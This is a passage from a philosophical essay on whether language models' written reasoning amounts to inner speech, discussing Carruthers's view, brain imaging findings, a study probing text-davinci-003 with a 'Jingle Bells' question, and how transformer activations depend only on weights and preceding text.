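Carruthers's claim about inner speech concerned conscious human thoughts. The experiments on models show which states affect an answer, but they don't test whether any of those states are conscious, so they can't confirm or refute his claim. Brain imaging is more relevant. Hao and colleagues cite studies in which the brain's language regions stayed largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. But Carruthers accepts that people reason without words, so these findings would count against him only if the reasoning was conscious and propositional.

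It is also unclear whether a model's written reasoning is inner speech. Mann and Gregory, in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, define inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent produces and has access to. They questioned an OpenAI model from 2022, and its replies included the claim that it had inner speech. When they asked for the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", which a person would probably find by silently reciting the song, it answered "Bells" instead of "sleigh". They found the evidence mixed at best. Later models produce reasoning that users may not see, and *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares this reasoning with human introspection in a deliberately minimal sense. But the network still receives the text as input, so hiding it from users doesn't make it internal to the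 network.

A person's memories and intentions can settle which kind of "bank" a thought is about, even when the sentence doesn't. An ordinary transformer's activations, by contrast, depend only on its weights and the text so far. Given the question and the unfinished reasoning, a new run of the same model computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The same network can therefore recover from the text whichever bank the model's state favours, even if a human reader can't.
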